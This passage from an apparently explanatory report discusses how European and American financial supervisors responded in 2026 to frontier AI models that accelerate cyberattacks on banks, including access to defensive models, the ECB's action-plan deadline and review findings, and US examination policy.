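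The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with bank supervisors, took a calmer view in September 2026. It said that the foundations of resilience remain sound and that banks have to put them into practice faster. Buch takes a similar position in her letter, writing that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase their speed and scale. She relies on the EU's existing rules.

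Others emphasise that defenders can use the same models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Andrew Bailey on the "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defense". Bailey chairs the board, an international body of financial authorities, but it also wants firms to prepare for disruption across several institutions at once.

These bodies differ in tone, but they all think the risk has grown and that banks need to repair flaws faster and recover better. Even the ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. In the short to medium term, it expects attackers to keep a decisive advantage, because banks must test every change and keep their services running, while criminals can fail as often as they like.

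The main disagreement is over whether doing the present work faster would be enough. It probably would be for most flaws in a bank's own systems, since the attacks that Britain's cyber security agency saw in November exploited no new weaknesses. The ESRB has the better argument about shared suppliers and about the days after a large attack. Faster work at North doesn't make a supplier that serves 200 banks any safer, and if every bank plans to hire the same specialists, acting faster won't give them more specialists to hire.

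### Who can use the strongest models for defence

AI can help defenders only if they have access to it. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest cyber models to selected companies and governments, under schemes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak, so that these organisations could find and fix flaws before criminals got similar tools.

Most of the first institutions to get access were American. The schemes later added some European institutions, but not in every EU country. Anthropic then withdrew access to its latest models, citing American export controls, and the ESRB described Glasswing as effectively halted. In July, Francesco Canepa of Reuters reported that euro-area banks still had no access to Mythos. Those banks had to prepare for attacks by models as strong as Mythos without being able to use such a model to test their own systems.

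Small banks were at a disadvantage even where the large ones had access. Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reported in May that smaller institutions were relying on intelligence from larger banks. This intelligence helps when the flaw is in software they all use, but does little for flaws in a small bank's own programs, which no other bank has reason to examine.

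Being denied access to Mythos matters less now than it did in July, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since passed a harder test for far less money. But Astra did so with its safeguards off. Those safeguards may hinder a bank's security staff, who need to look for the same flaws as a criminal, unless OpenAI makes an exception for them. The ESRB also warns that Europe cannot count on early access to future models, since nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese.

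### What supervisors did in 2026

European supervisors acted first. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that by late May the European Central Bank was pressing banks to repair flaws faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations. On 7 July, the day the ESRB published a formal warning about the new models, Buch sent her letter to the institutions that the ECB supervises directly, which number 110 according to *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans* (The Star, 2026). They include the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

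Buch gave the banks until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, named responsibilities and dates. She told them to start with systems exposed to the internet, faster repairs, better detection and checks on suppliers. In the longer term, she wanted them to replace outdated technology and strengthen recovery, and she suggested exercises that simulate fast attacks on many systems at once. She also told them to deal with weaknesses found in earlier inspections and the 2024 recovery test. To free up bank staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027.

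Three weeks after the deadline, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks as AI threats loom* that the ECB's annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of banks and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. The scores are more worrying, because a deficiency can be minor.

On 7 December, Buch said that the ECB was still assessing the plans and would share its findings with the banks, according to EconoTimes. Seyfferth (2026), in *EZB prüft Banken-Pläne gegen Cyberangriffe mit KI*, also describes the review as under way. The plans may well have improved security, but customers have no way to tell. EconoTimes reported in early December that at least one large bank, HSBC, was putting non-essential system changes on hold to concentrate on security.

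The Federal Reserve has preferred to leave more to the banks. In July, Canepa described the tone of the Fed and the Bank of England as softer than the ECB's. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in September that boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents, but that supervisors should tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity.

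Tailoring saves small banks a lot of paperwork, but the New York Fed study gives a reason to be cautious about judging banks by assets alone. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, a successful attack on a well-chosen group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets would have impaired one of the top five banks. Including the small American branches of foreign banks, which handle very large payments for their size, raises the number to 180 days. A supervisor who considered payments as well as assets would watch those branches more closely, which Bowman's word "complexity" allows for.

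By October, American regulators were questioning banks more closely. Anand and colleagues reported for Reuters, citing six unnamed people, that three American regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The ECB and the Bank of England were pressing for better recovery plans. Some of the sources feared serious disruption sooner than they had previously expected, and an executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. The executive may be right, but one anonymous person's worry is weak evidence for that timing.

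American examiners may find it harder to act on the answers they get. Federal regulators had recently set a higher threshold for formally criticising a bank and for escalating that criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to drop these policies, warning that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

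There is a fair case for some limit, because a bank whose engineers spend the week answering minor criticisms has fewer people repairing serious flaws. The ECB postponed its questionnaire for much the same reason. But a cyber weakness usually costs a bank nothing until someone exploits it. If examiners must wait for clear signs of financial harm before they can insist on a repair, a backup that nobody has tried to restore may seem minor until North needs it.
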